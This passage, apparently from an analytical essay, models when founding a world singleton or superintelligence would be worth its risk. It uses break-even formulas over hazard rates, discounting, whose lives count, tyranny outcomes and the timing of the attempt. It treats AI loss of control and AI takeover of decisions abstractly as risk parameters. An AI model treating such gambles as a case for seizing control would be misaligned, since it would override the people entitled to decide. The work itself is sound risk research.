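Belief in the time of perils can count for or against a singleton, depending on what ends the danger. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, and a singleton would cut it to 0.01% at once. If the risk would fall to the same level after two centuries in a multipolar world anyway, the singleton would only spare humanity those two centuries of high risk. p* is then 1 − 0.8², or 36%, for any horizon of two centuries or longer.

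| What ends the danger | p* over 100 centuries |
|---|---|
| It ends without a singleton after 2 centuries | 36% |
| It ends without a singleton after 5 centuries | 67% |
| It ends without a singleton after 10 centuries | 89% |
| Only a singleton can end it | nearly 100% |
| Nothing can end it, not even a singleton | 0% |

Someone who is unsure which row is right can combine them. Let q be the chance that the danger would end without a singleton after two centuries, and w the chance that a successfully founded singleton would end it at once. If the danger never ends, humanity has about one chance in five billion of lasting a hundred centuries, so those cases hardly count on either path. The multipolar chance of survival is then roughly 0.64q, compared with (1 − p)w for the gamble, which gives

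p* = 1 − 0.64q/w.

p* is 68% if q is 30% and w is 60%, and also if q is 1% and w is 2%. Bentham's Bulldog is right that even a small chance of near-zero risk matters a great deal to the value of preventing extinction, but the gamble depends on how that chance differs between the two paths. If q is 50% and w is 30%, p* is negative, and founding a singleton would be a mistake even if it carried no danger.

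Jebari and Adler argue that rivalry causes most of the danger, which is a reason to think that w is greater than q. Ord describes defences against pandemics, and these are a reason to raise q, because rival countries could build them too.

### Several dangerous periods

The danger could also fall and then return. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends Ord's and Thorstad's models so that the risk of extinction can change every year. It combines four risk paths with five assumptions about how the value of a year grows. The table shows the benefit of cutting the risk by a ten-thousandth of its size if every year has the same value, measured in years of life in the present world.

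| Path | Yearly risk | Benefit if the cut lasts 1 year | Benefit if it lasts 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same every year | 0.0001 | 0.044 |
| Time of perils | high for a while, then low for good | 0.0018 | 0.31 |
| Two great filters | high, low, high again, then low for good | 0.0015 | 0.38 |
| Exponential decay | falls steadily towards a minimum | 0.0001 | 0.049 |

A great filter is a hurdle that a civilisation must clear to last. Muñoz Morán suggests that AI might be one, and that later ones could include leaving a dying Sun or meeting hostile aliens. A second filter lowers the benefit of a one-year cut in risk by about a fifth, because humanity has less chance of reaching a long future. But it raises the benefit of a 2,000-year cut by about a fifth, because the longer protection covers both filters. A durable singleton would have the same advantage. If each filter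 carries a 20% risk and the singleton would make all of them safe, p* is 20% for one filter, 36% for two and 49% for three.

Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most measures last more than 50 years, since actions that reduce risk both drastically and for a long time are rare. Creating a singleton would have to be one of these rare actions.

One of Muñoz Morán's worked examples shows how much p* depends on whether the yearly risk falls. The risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for the first century, or 20% in total, and then 0.01% a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Humanity can expect to last 5,117 years, and halving the risk for the first five years adds 28.6 years to that. With a singleton that held the risk at 0.01% from the start, humanity could expect to last 6,321 years, which gives a p* of 19%. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.2229% throughout, humanity could expect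 to last only 448 years without a singleton, and p* would be 93%.

At the 0.01% annual risk of the low-risk periods in these scenarios, humanity would have only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 100,000 years. Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future is finite on all the paths as long as the risk settles at some level above zero. If the risk falls to zero fast enough for H to be finite, humanity has a nonzero chance of lasting forever, and in an infinite universe the expected number of years is infinite with or without a singleton. We then can't choose between the two options by comparing expected years, but comparing the chances of survival still gives p* = 1 − e^(−H).

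Muñoz Morán warns against reading much into any one figure, because there is very little data to fit such a model to.

### A constant rate of unknown size

Suppose the risk per century is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. Using the average rate of 10.05% overstates p*, giving 65% over ten centuries.

The right method is to calculate the chance of survival at each rate, then average the two chances. Humanity has a 10.7% chance of lasting ten centuries at the higher rate and a 99.0% chance at the lower one. The average is 54.9%, so if a singleton would remove all the risk, p* is 45%.

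| Horizon | p* if the risk is 20% per century | p* if it is 0.1% | Correct p* with even odds | p* from the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 centuries | 89% | 1.0% | 45% | 65% |
| 100 centuries | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 55% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 centuries | nearly 100% | 63% | 82% | nearly 100% |

Using the average rate assumes that a separate coin toss decides whether each century is dangerous, so over a long period some dangerous centuries are almost certain. If the rate is fixed but unknown, there is only one toss, and humanity has a 50% chance of being in the safer world throughout. The average rate always overstates p* beyond the first century, because the chance of survival falls steeply at first as the rate rises and then levels off near zero.

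The lower rate therefore has more influence as the horizon grows. Rendall applies this to the Stern Review's extinction rate of 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and one ten times lower are equally credible, their simple average is 0.055% a year. The constant rate that gives the same chance of survival as an even mix of the two is 0.045% over 1,000 years and 0.017% over 10,000. Rendall says the combined rate ends up much closer to Ng's, which is true over 10,000 years but not over 1,000.

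Averaging p* is also a mistake if the singleton would remove only part of the risk. If it would halve the hazard at the same two rates, p* over ten centuries is 67% in the dangerous world and 0.5% in the safer one, which average 34%. But the average chance of survival is 54.9% without the singleton and 66.1% with it, which gives a p* of only 17%. The correct figure is lower because a failed founding does the most damage in the safer world, where humanity would almost certainly have survived.

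Survival is also evidence about the rate. After ten centuries without a catastrophe, the chance that the true rate is 20% would fall from one half to about 10%, because at that rate humanity would probably have died out by then. The estimated risk for the next century would fall from 10% to 2%, and p* over the next ten centuries from 45% to about 10%. These estimates would fall because people had learned that the rate was probably the lower one, even though the rate itself had not changed.

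Someone with no idea of the rate might treat every value from 0 to 100% per century as equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then the average of (1 − r)^n over all values of r, which works out at

1/(n + 1).

Humanity would have one chance in two of surviving one century, one in eleven of surviving ten and one in 101 of surviving a hundred. A constant risk of 50% per century, the average rate, would give only one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten. The risk in each century, given survival up to then, falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, which matches Laplace's rule of succession for estimating the chance of an event from its record. These risks fall too slowly to have a finite sum, so p* still rises towards 100%, reaching 91% at ten centuries and 99% at a hundred.

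A one-in-two chance of catastrophe in the first century is absurdly pessimistic, but some evidence of survival lowers the estimate. After eight centuries without a catastrophe, the estimated risk for the next century would be 10%, and p* over the next ten centuries would be 53%, compared with 65% if the 10% rate were certain.

Lowering published estimates to account for past survival counts the same evidence twice, because the people who made them already knew that humanity had survived. The survival record also covers only the dangers that existed at the time. Eight decades without a civilisation-ending nuclear war are some evidence against a very high rate for nuclear weapons, but they are no evidence about the risk from a superintelligence.

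## Choosing the horizon, the discount rate and what counts as value

A comparison over a fixed period ignores everything after its last year, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which year that should be. The alternative is to count every future year, giving later years less weight if there is a reason to. The choice of horizon then becomes a choice of discount rate, which is mostly an ethical question. The result of the comparison also depends on whose lives count and how bad the worst outcomes are.

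### The formula for an unlimited future

Suppose every year in which humanity avoids catastrophe is worth v, and the years after a catastrophe are worth nothing. A year that lies t years ahead has a chance e^(−mt) of being a good one in the multipolar world, and discounting multiplies its value by e^(−dt). Adding up all the years from now on gives

v∫e^(−(d+m)t)dt = v/(d + m).

By the same reasoning, the future under an established singleton is worth v/(d + s). The founding succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the gamble is worth (1 − p)v/(d + s). The two paths are equally good when

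p* = 1 − (d + s)/(d + m) = (m − s)/(d + m).

The yearly value v cancels out. Suppose the ongoing hazard m is 0.1% a year and the singleton would be perfectly safe, so s is zero.

| Discount rate per year | Value of the multipolar future, in present years | Value under an established singleton | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | unlimited | 100% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 91 | 100 | 9% |
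| 3% | 32 | 33 | 3% |

The quantity 1/(d + s) is an effective horizon. At a discount rate of 1%, the whole future under a perfectly safe singleton is worth as much as a hundred certain years without discounting, and p* is close to the 9.5% that the fixed-period formula gives for a century. At 3%, 95% of the value lies in the first hundred years, and a year five centuries away counts for about one three-millionth of a present one. The effective horizon also gives a quick way to find the break-even risk, because

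p*/(1 − p*) = (m − s) × 1/(d + s).

Multiplying a hazard of 0.1% a year by an effective horizon of 100 years gives 0.1, so a gamble that removes the hazard breaks even at odds of one chance of disaster to ten of success.

Discounting doesn't shrink the baseline transition risk b in the same way, because it comes near the start of the multipolar path. Including b gives p* = 1 − (1 − b)(d + s)/(d + m), which falls towards b as the discount rate rises. If b is 10%, p* is 13% at a discount rate of 3%. Someone who cares little about the distant future may therefore still favour a singleton, but only as a safer way through the next few decades.

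### When life is better or worse under the singleton

The yearly value no longer cancels out if it differs between the two paths. If a year under the singleton is worth k times as much as a year without one, the formula becomes

p* = 1 − (d + s)/(k(d + m)).

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) derives a threshold of this form for the remaining life expectancy of people alive today. The table applies the formula to humanity, with m at 0.1% a year and s at 0.01%.

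| Discount rate per year | p* if the years are equally good | If years under the singleton are twice as good | If they are a tenth worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 72% | 39% |
| 1% | 8% | 54% | below zero |
| 3% | 3% | 51% | below zero |

Without discounting, the quality of life under the singleton hardly affects the answer, because the singleton's future is ten times as long as the alternative. At a discount rate of 1% or more, the answer depends almost entirely on quality, and a singleton that made life a tenth worse would be a mistake even if founding it were perfectly safe.

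A high k is hard to justify, even though meeting just Armstrong's low bar, life no worse than in today's rich democracies, would be a great improvement for most of the world. Most hopes for a far better life rest on what a superintelligence could do for medicine and wealth, and rival powers might build superintelligences too. Crediting those benefits only to the singleton is the same mistake as leaving the baseline transition risk out of the multipolar path.

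### Zero discounting and perfect safety

If d and s are both zero, p* is 100% for any m above zero. Even if the multipolar world's hazard were one in a billion a year, founding a singleton with a 99.9999% chance of disaster would be worth it by the formula, because the good outcome has infinite value and any chance of it therefore has infinite expected value.

The same mathematics can support the opposite policy. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare a world in which AI takes over economic and political decisions with one in which it does not. They assume that AI poses no extinction risk in the second world, and their baseline leaves out other causes of extinction. Without discounting, the second world has infinite value and is better than any world in which extinction is certain at some date, however late. Infinite value favours caution in their model and the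 gamble in the singleton formula because each assigns zero ongoing extinction risk to a different path. When both paths have infinite value, Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison as undefined.

Blaming the inputs is a weaker defence of the method than it seems, because p* can stay close to 100% when they are changed. No real singleton would be perfectly safe, and any positive s makes the total finite, but with s at one in a million a year, p* is still 99.9%. With s at zero, a discount rate of one in a billion a year gives 99.9999%, and ending the count after a billion years instead of discounting gives about the same figure.

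The infinity comes from the inputs, but the willingness to accept near-certain ruin comes mostly from the method of adding up years without limit and multiplying by probabilities. Anyone who finds a 99% chance of ruin unacceptable at s = 0.0001% has to reject one of those steps. They could discount the future, count fewer people, or refuse to rank gambles by expected value, and each option needs its own defence.

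### Reasons for and against discounting later lives

Economists discount future money for two main reasons. People will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good, and some economists think that later wellbeing matters less simply because it is later. The second reason is called pure time preference. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds the two together:

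discount rate for money = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The formula for p* is already in units of value, not money, so only δ belongs in d. In 2014, economists who had published on long-term discounting recommended rates for an international body to use. The median recommendation was 2% for money and 0.5% for pure time preference. If m is 0.1% and s is zero, p* is 17% at the 0.5% rate, whereas the 2% rate would wrongly give 5%.

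Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". At a rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as 148 deaths five hundred years from now, and few people can say why the later victims should matter less. The Stern Review agreed with Ramsey.

The economist Tyler Cowen added an argument about a single life. Suppose a woman could live either in this century or in the next, would be slightly happier in the next, and nobody else would be affected. A positive rate of pure time preference can rank living later as the worse outcome, even though it is better for her and worse for nobody.

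The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people who discount for time often have another reason in mind, such as that distant benefits may be less certain or that early benefits may help produce others. He thought people should count such reasons directly, since they don't grow at a steady rate over time. The most common doubt about a singleton's later benefits is that it may not last. That doubt therefore belongs in the residual hazard or the breakup rate, where evidence about institutions can change it, and not in the discount rate.

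The first argument for a positive rate of pure time preference appeals to partiality. Most people think they may favour their own children over strangers, and Kenneth Arrow thought a generation might favour itself in a similar way. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen notes that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero, but suggests that they may have neglected reasons of this kind, which depend on who is acting. He also discusses one of Parfit's objections, that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may spend more on a daughter than on a stranger, but that hardly makes it less serious to injure the stranger. The objection is strong when founding a singleton might leave people under a tyranny in five hundred years, but weaker when it might cause extinction, because it is disputed whether people are harmed by never being born.

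Arrow also argued that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from the living. On some plausible assumptions, they would have to save over two-thirds of their income for people who will be richer anyway. Critics reply that the figure is lower under different assumptions about growth, or about how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. They add that valuing future lives equally does not create a duty to maximise total value. The singleton gamble would require a much greater sacrifice than saving. With m at 0.1%, s at 0.01% and no discounting, the formula implies that living people should accept up to a 90% chance of catastrophe for the sake of later generations.

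Another argument for discounting is that people discount their own futures, so a democratic government that represents them should do the same. But some of that impatience reflects the chance that a person will die before the benefit arrives, which is no reason for a whole society to care less about its descendants, who have no vote.

Economists in the 2014 survey disagreed widely about the rate of pure time preference. Of the 180 who recommended one, 38% chose 0.1% or less, and zero was the most common answer. The mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. With m at 0.1% and s at zero, rates from zero to 8% give values of p* from 100% down to about 1%.

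Someone who is unsure which rate is right might average the value of each path over the possible rates. With even odds between zero and 1%, and s at 0.01%, p* is 89%, almost the same as the 90% for zero alone. The zero rate dominates the average because it gives the future a much larger total value. That is reasonable if the two totals are on a common scale, but someone who doubts that they are has no reason to let one rate determine the result.

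### Counting extinction risk once

The Stern Review's discount rate of 0.1% a year is easy to misuse in the formula because it represents the chance that humanity will no longer exist. Someone who sets m at 0.1% for that reason and then also uses the Review's rate for d counts the same risk twice. With s at 0.01%, this lowers p* from 90% to 45%, although the person doesn't believe that later people matter any less.

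The Review could include extinction risk in the discount rate because it treated that risk as independent of the choices it was studying, using a meteorite as its metaphor. But the choice about a singleton is partly a choice about that risk. A hazard in d applies equally to both paths, so putting extinction risk there assumes that the singleton can't remove it. That assumption is correct only for the irreducible background risk, which can go in d if m and s both exclude it.

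Bostrom avoids counting the danger twice by modelling deaths separately and using the discount rate only for pure time preference. Growiec and Prettner model the chance of human survival explicitly but also say that their discount rate may reflect fear of death or extinction, so their higher rates may count some of the danger twice.

### Whose lives count

On an impersonal total view, every life matters equally whenever it occurs, and more good lives are better. The discount rate is then zero and the effective horizon is 1/s, which is 10,000 years if s is 0.01%. Population growth lengthens the horizon further. Growiec and Prettner show that steady population growth can be subtracted from the discount rate when the aim is to maximise total welfare, but not when the aim is to maximise average welfare. For example, at a discount rate of 1%, population growth of 0.5% a year raises p* from 8%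 to 15% when the aim is to maximise total welfare.

Others think a choice can only be good or bad for people who already exist. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive today at roughly 40 years, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. This rate replaces d in the formula. With the same m and s, the average person can expect 38.5 more years in the multipolar world and 39.8 under the singleton, so p* is only 3.5%. A person with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 5%, and a person with 10 years left less than 1%.

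This ordering reverses if the singleton is a superintelligence that can slow ageing. The old and the sick then have the most to gain from acting soon, as Bostrom points out, and the tolerable risk is much higher for nearly everyone. Existing people have very little reason to gamble on a singleton that only prevents wars and pandemics, since most of them will die of other causes.

A government's planning period is shorter still. British and French guidance on public projects applies its main discount rate to the first 30 years. The table compares these views, keeping m at 0.1% and s at 0.01% and counting the years of life within each horizon.

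| What counts | Horizon | p* |
|---|---|---|
| All future lives equally | effectively 10,000 years | 90% |
| People alive now | their remaining lives, about 40 years on average | 3.5% |
| People alive now, their children and grandchildren | about a century | 4.4% |
| What happens within a planning period | 30 years | 1.3% |

The last two figures are about half of those for the chance of being alive at the end of the period, because a later catastrophe cuts off, on average, only half of the period.

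A 30-year horizon is convenient for decisions about bridges, but here it would lead each government in turn to refuse a 3% gamble, even though the cumulative risk after ten such periods would be 26%. If nobody can forecast further than 30 years, that is a reason to be uncertain about m and s, but it doesn't justify giving later lives no value, as ending the count there does.

### Risk aversion

The formulas so far assign equal value to a certain thousand years and an even chance of two thousand years or none. But Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Economists model this reluctance by letting each extra year add less value than the one before. In a common version, the value of a life of T years is proportional to T^(1−γ), where a higher γ means more aversion to risk. Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26, a typical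 value from health economics, and finds that it makes the best policy more cautious but does not change it radically.

If the lifetime of a civilisation followed the same rule, then with no discounting the break-even risk would be

p* = 1 − (s/m)^(1−γ).

With m at 0.1% and s at 0.01%, it is 90% when γ is zero, 82% at 0.26, 68% at 0.5 and 21% at 0.9. There is a serious objection to using the rule this way. A person's ninetieth year may add less to their life than their twentieth did, but people in the distant future would not enjoy their lives less because others had lived before them. On a total view, the rule gives less weight to people because they are born later, so it needs the same kind of defence as pure time preference.

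Growiec and Prettner apply risk aversion to wealth instead. They ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster growth under AI. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after the takeover, the answer depends almost entirely on θ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

| θ | Chance of extinction the planner would accept |
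|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The middle figure is 0.0028% in the paper's text but 0.0028, or 0.28%, in its table. The fall is so steep because wellbeing has an upper limit when θ is above 1, and people at today's level of consumption are already close to it. Most empirical estimates of θ are above 1, which undermines the argument for gambling on a singleton to become rich.

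It weakens the argument from safety much less. A 0.28% tolerance means the rich future is worth only 0.28% more than the ordinary one. Adding that gain to a singleton that cuts the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, at the same 3% discount rate, raises p* only from 2.9% to 3.2%, so nearly all of the tolerable risk comes from the reduction in hazard.

Individual attitudes to risk may also be a poor guide to how much risk humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner argue that people can tolerate some risk of their own deaths because children and other survivors carry on, whereas nobody carries on after extinction. They also expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies would make the decision, and that these people's careers suggest they are unusually willing to take such risks.

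### Maximising survival or expected value

Risk aversion does not affect the choice of a person who cares only about whether humanity is alive at a certain date. There are only two possible outcomes, so the better path is the one with the higher chance of survival. Attitudes to risk matter only when there are more than two outcomes, such as an early catastrophe, a late one and none.

The two criteria can give very different answers even over the same period. With m at 0.1%, s at 0.01% and a horizon of 1,000 years, p* is 59% if we compare the chances of surviving the period and 34% if we compare the expected years of life within it.

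Bostrom once proposed "maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome. The rule agrees with expected value if most of the value lies beyond the dangerous period. If those 1,000 years lead to a safe future worth another million years on either path, expected value also gives 59%, because the 1,000 years are a tiny part of the total. If no safe future is coming, maximising the chance of survival to a distant date treats extinction tomorrow as no worse than extinction just before that date, although billions of people would have lived in between.

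Expected value has the opposite weakness, since a tiny chance of an enormous future can outweigh everything else. For a comparison over a few centuries, expected years of life is the better measure because it counts the people who live during that period. Maximising survival suits someone who expects safety to follow, but that person has to explain why it would follow without a singleton as well as with one.

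### Outcomes worse than extinction

All the calculations above give a failed founding a value of zero. Growiec and Prettner build this into their model, which scores extinction as zero and has nothing below it. But a singleton that tortured or enslaved its population for thousands of years could be worse than an empty world. Let such a tyranny be L times as bad as a successful singleton is good, let x be the share of failed foundings that end in one, and let p₀ be the break-even risk when every failure counts as zero. The two paths are equally good when

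(1 − p) − pxL = 1 − p₀,

which gives

p* = p₀/(1 + xL).

The table uses a p₀ of 90%, which follows from no discounting and a hazard of 0.1% a year without a singleton and 0.01% a year with one.

| Share of failed foundings that end in such a tyranny | p* if L is 1 | If L is 10 | If L is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 45% | 8% |
| 50% | 60% | 15% | 2% |
| 100% | 45% | 8% | 1% |

Independent states can also produce a permanent tyranny, and so can a good singleton that later goes bad. If a share y of those catastrophes would be equally terrible, then without discounting the formula becomes p* = p₀/(1 + (x − y)L). When x and y are equal, tyranny cancels out and p* is 90% again. Tyranny counts against the gamble only to the extent that a failed founding is more likely than other catastrophes to end in it. Caplan estimates that a lasting world tyranny is far more likely after unification,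 which suggests that x is much larger than y.

Combining Ord's 10% for AI with Caplan's 25% for tyranny gave an establishment risk of 32.5%, about 69% of which comes from tyranny. If y is close to zero, that risk exceeds p* once L is above 2.6. L is the badness of each year multiplied by the relative length of the tyranny, so it can reach 2.6 without torture. If each year were only a fifth as bad as a year under a good singleton is good, a tyranny that lasted 13 times as long would be enough. Discounting at 1% a year greatly reduces the effect of length, because nearly all of the value or suffering that counts then lies in the first few centuries.

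Negative outcomes also undermine the argument for accepting any gamble when d and s are both zero. If the good singleton would last forever, a bad one might too. The gamble then carries a chance of infinite value and a chance of infinite harm, so its expected value is undefined.

Many people would say that even a harsh tyranny is no worse than extinction, since most people who have lived under one wanted to go on living. But if those lives have positive value, a long tyranny can be better than a shorter free future on the total view. A tyranny lasting 10,000 years, with each year worth a fifth of an ordinary one, has a value of 2,000 ordinary years. That is twice the value of a free world expected to last 1,000 years, so certain tyranny would be better than leaving the world as it is. Scoring the tyranny as zero avoids this result but gives no weight to the lives of the people in it. Avoiding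 both results requires valuing something besides the total of good years, such as people's freedom to govern themselves, and deciding how many years of life it is worth.

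## Gambling now, later or never

The break-even risks so far come from comparing founding a singleton today with never founding one. People may also be able to make the founding safer and try later. A gamble today can be far better than never founding a singleton and still be much worse than founding one in thirty years.

Suppose the ongoing hazard m is 0.1% a year, an established singleton would be perfectly safe, and founding one today carries a 20% risk. Founding one today is clearly better than never founding one, because the 20% risk is well below p*, which is 63% over a thousand years and 100% over an unlimited future without discounting. Now suppose that research lowers the establishment risk exponentially, at a rate of 10% a year. The table shows the chance that humanity survives the wait and then founds the singleton safely.

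| Years of waiting | Risk of the founding by then | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 36.8% | 36.8% |

The best time to gamble is about 30 years from now. Acting 20 years too early lowers the chance of survival by 4.4 percentage points, while acting 20 years too late lowers it by only 1.1, because the risk of founding the singleton falls quickly at first and the ongoing hazard accumulates slowly.

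### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder, a physicist who has worked on existential risk at Oxford, published a simple rule for this choice in July 2021. In Binder's model, people can build a superintelligence at any time. If it shares their aims, humanity achieves its full potential, and if it does not, humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to make the good outcome as likely as possible. The same model fits a singleton if p(t) is the establishment risk at time t. The chance of success is then

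W(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate m. It raises the second at the rate −p′/(1 − p), where p′ is the yearly change in p, which is negative when the risk is falling. Waiting therefore pays as long as

−p′/(1 − p) > m.

If p falls exponentially at rate k, then −p′ equals kp, and the condition becomes kp > m(1 − p). The time to act comes when p has fallen to

m/(m + k).

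With k at 10%, this threshold is about 1% if m is 0.1% a year and about 9% if m is 1% a year. At the threshold, the odds of disaster against success are m to k, so only the ratio of the two rates matters.

The rule compares acting now with acting slightly later, so it can fail if progress comes in jumps. If the gamble's risk stayed at 20% for ten years and a breakthrough then cut it to 2%, following the rule would mean acting at once, because the risk is not falling today. But waiting ten years would raise the chance of success from 80% to 97%.

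There is also a limit on how long anyone should wait, however far the gamble's risk falls, because humanity may not survive the wait. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has an 80% chance of lasting 223 years, so a perfectly safe founding after that time would be no better than a founding today with a 20% risk of failure. Those 223 years are the gamble's payback time.

Binder concludes that if the hazard never drops below some minimum, people should eventually build the machine no matter how dangerous it is, because they would otherwise certainly go extinct. But if there is no such minimum and the hazard falls fast enough, humanity may survive without a singleton, and founding one may never be worth attempting if research cannot make it safe.

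### How waiting changes the formula

The rule becomes easier to compare with the earlier results when it includes a residual hazard s and a discount rate d. The break-even risk against never acting is (m − s)/(m + d). The threshold for acting now instead of waiting is

(m − s)/(m + d + k).

Bostrom derives this formula in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, using the death rate of living people instead of the hazard to humanity. The only change is the k in the denominator, so the chance of a safer attempt later lowers the tolerable risk exactly as an extra discount rate would. The table uses m = 0.1% and s = 0.01% a year.

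| Discount rate per year | p* against never acting | Threshold for acting now if k is 1% | If k is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8.2% | 0.89% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 7.5% | 0.88% |
| 1% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 0.81% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.69% |

The discount rate matters a great deal when the alternative is never to act, but hardly at all when the alternative is to wait and k is 10%. People who disagree completely about future generations can therefore agree that a 20% gamble should wait. A better life under the singleton doesn't change this much either. However good that life is, the threshold cannot rise above (m + d)/(m + d + k), because the life would be just as good if it started later.

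The threshold applies only to risks that research can reduce. In the earlier example, a 10% risk of losing control of the machine and a 25% risk of tyranny gave an establishment risk of 32.5%. Suppose the machine risk falls at 10% a year and the risk of tyranny stays constant. The total would never fall to 1%, so someone who waited for that would wait forever. The risk of tyranny multiplies the chance of success by 0.75 at every date, so it doesn't affect the best date. The best time to act is when the machine risk reaches 1%, after about 23 years, when the total is still 25.7%. Whether that total is acceptable at all is a separate question that depends on p*.

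### Actors who fear for their own survival

The hazard in the formula depends on whose survival counts. Humanity might face an extinction risk of 0.1% a year while a government threatened by nuclear war sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction. With k at 10%, the government would act once the gamble's risk fell to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1%.

Binder points out that sharing a safety method could increase existential risk. If the method brought the risk below the government's threshold but left it above humanity's, the government would go ahead too early. In his model, this happens only in a special situation.

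Suppose a careful project has a method that cuts the risk to 5% and plans to wait until the risk falls to 1%, which takes about 16 years. A government without the method faces a 15% risk. If the project keeps its method secret, the government will still reach its 9% threshold in five years and act then, giving humanity a 90.5% chance of success. If the project shares the method, the government will act at once, with a 95% chance of success. Sharing helps here because the government would have acted before the project anyway.

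If the government's risk without the method is 50% instead, it will need 17 years to reach its threshold, and the careful project will act first, with a 97.4% chance of success. Sharing would lower that chance to 95%. Sharing is more dangerous the further the reckless actor is from being able to act on its own.

### How long a delay humanity can afford

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese put the risk from a superintelligence created in 2022 at 50% and guessed that alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point a year. At that speed, researchers would solve the problem in about 50 years. From Ord's estimates for nuclear war, environmental damage and natural dangers, he roughly estimated that each year of delay adds only about 0.003% of state risk. By these figures, a year's research would remove about 300 times as much risk as a year's delay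 adds, and McAleese concluded that humanity could wait a thousand years without much state risk building up.

A thousand years of this state risk adds up to about 3%, so a delay that long would be tolerable but not useful. On McAleese's assumptions, the risk from AI falls almost to zero after 50 years, so waiting longer gains nothing. Acting at that point gives a 99.8% chance of success.

McAleese's conclusion changes once he counts other dangerous technologies. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other human-made dangers, foreseen and unforeseen, combine to a risk of about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. A superintelligence that arrived first might get humanity through these dangers safely. McAleese therefore thinks delays of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise, and that hurrying might reduce the total risk if the other technologies are more dangerous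 than AI.

The right date depends on what each extra year adds and removes, not on how the two totals compare. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.09% a year. Even a 20% risk from the other technologies would be 0.22% a year, far less than the one percentage point that McAleese expects from a year's research. His figures support waiting about 50 years in either case, though the chance of success falls to about 96% when the other technologies are included at 8% per century. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. In the formula, this lowers m during the wait, which makes a longer wait worthwhile.

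Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes at least ten trillion possible human lives. He concluded that, for someone who counts all future lives equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This is because galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is only 1% of a billion.

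That calculation counts the good years lost by waiting, but not the chance of catastrophe during the wait. Cutting the gamble's risk by one percentage point offsets the danger of waiting roughly 10 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, or about 330 years at McAleese's 0.003%. If only natural dangers remained, at Ord's one in 10,000 per century, it would offset about 10,000 years. A delay of ten million years would require a hazard below one in a billion a year. The best date therefore depends on the hazard, and the possible lives lost to delay are almost irrelevant to it.

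For people who care only about those already alive, delay is much worse, because most living people would die before the singleton arrived. Bostrom noted in 2003 that they would have to balance safety against speed, and the delays he calculated for them in 2026 are usually no more than a few years.

### What makes the risk fall

All these thresholds depend on k, the rate at which the founding becomes safer. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes, and instead works out what some published judgments imply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. At that speed, it puts the chance that people permanently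 lose control of AI at 75%, and it thinks strict safety rules could cut this to about 40%.

Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause at the start of the period. For the pause to have that effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which compounds to 64% over a year. That equals a k of about 100% a year, ten times Binder's illustrative figure. McAleese's one percentage point a year is 2% of his starting risk of 50%.

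| Source of the rate | k per year | Threshold if m is 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, at the start | 2% | 4.8% |
| Binder's illustration | 10% | 1.0% |
| Gan's fit to the AI Futures Project's judgments | about 100% | 0.1% |

These rates differ fiftyfold, and all of them rest on guesses. Gan says the numbers are consequences of someone else's judgments, not estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but says it doesn't give regulators a number they could rely on. Nothing published in 2025 or 2026 establishes how large k is, or even that it is positive.

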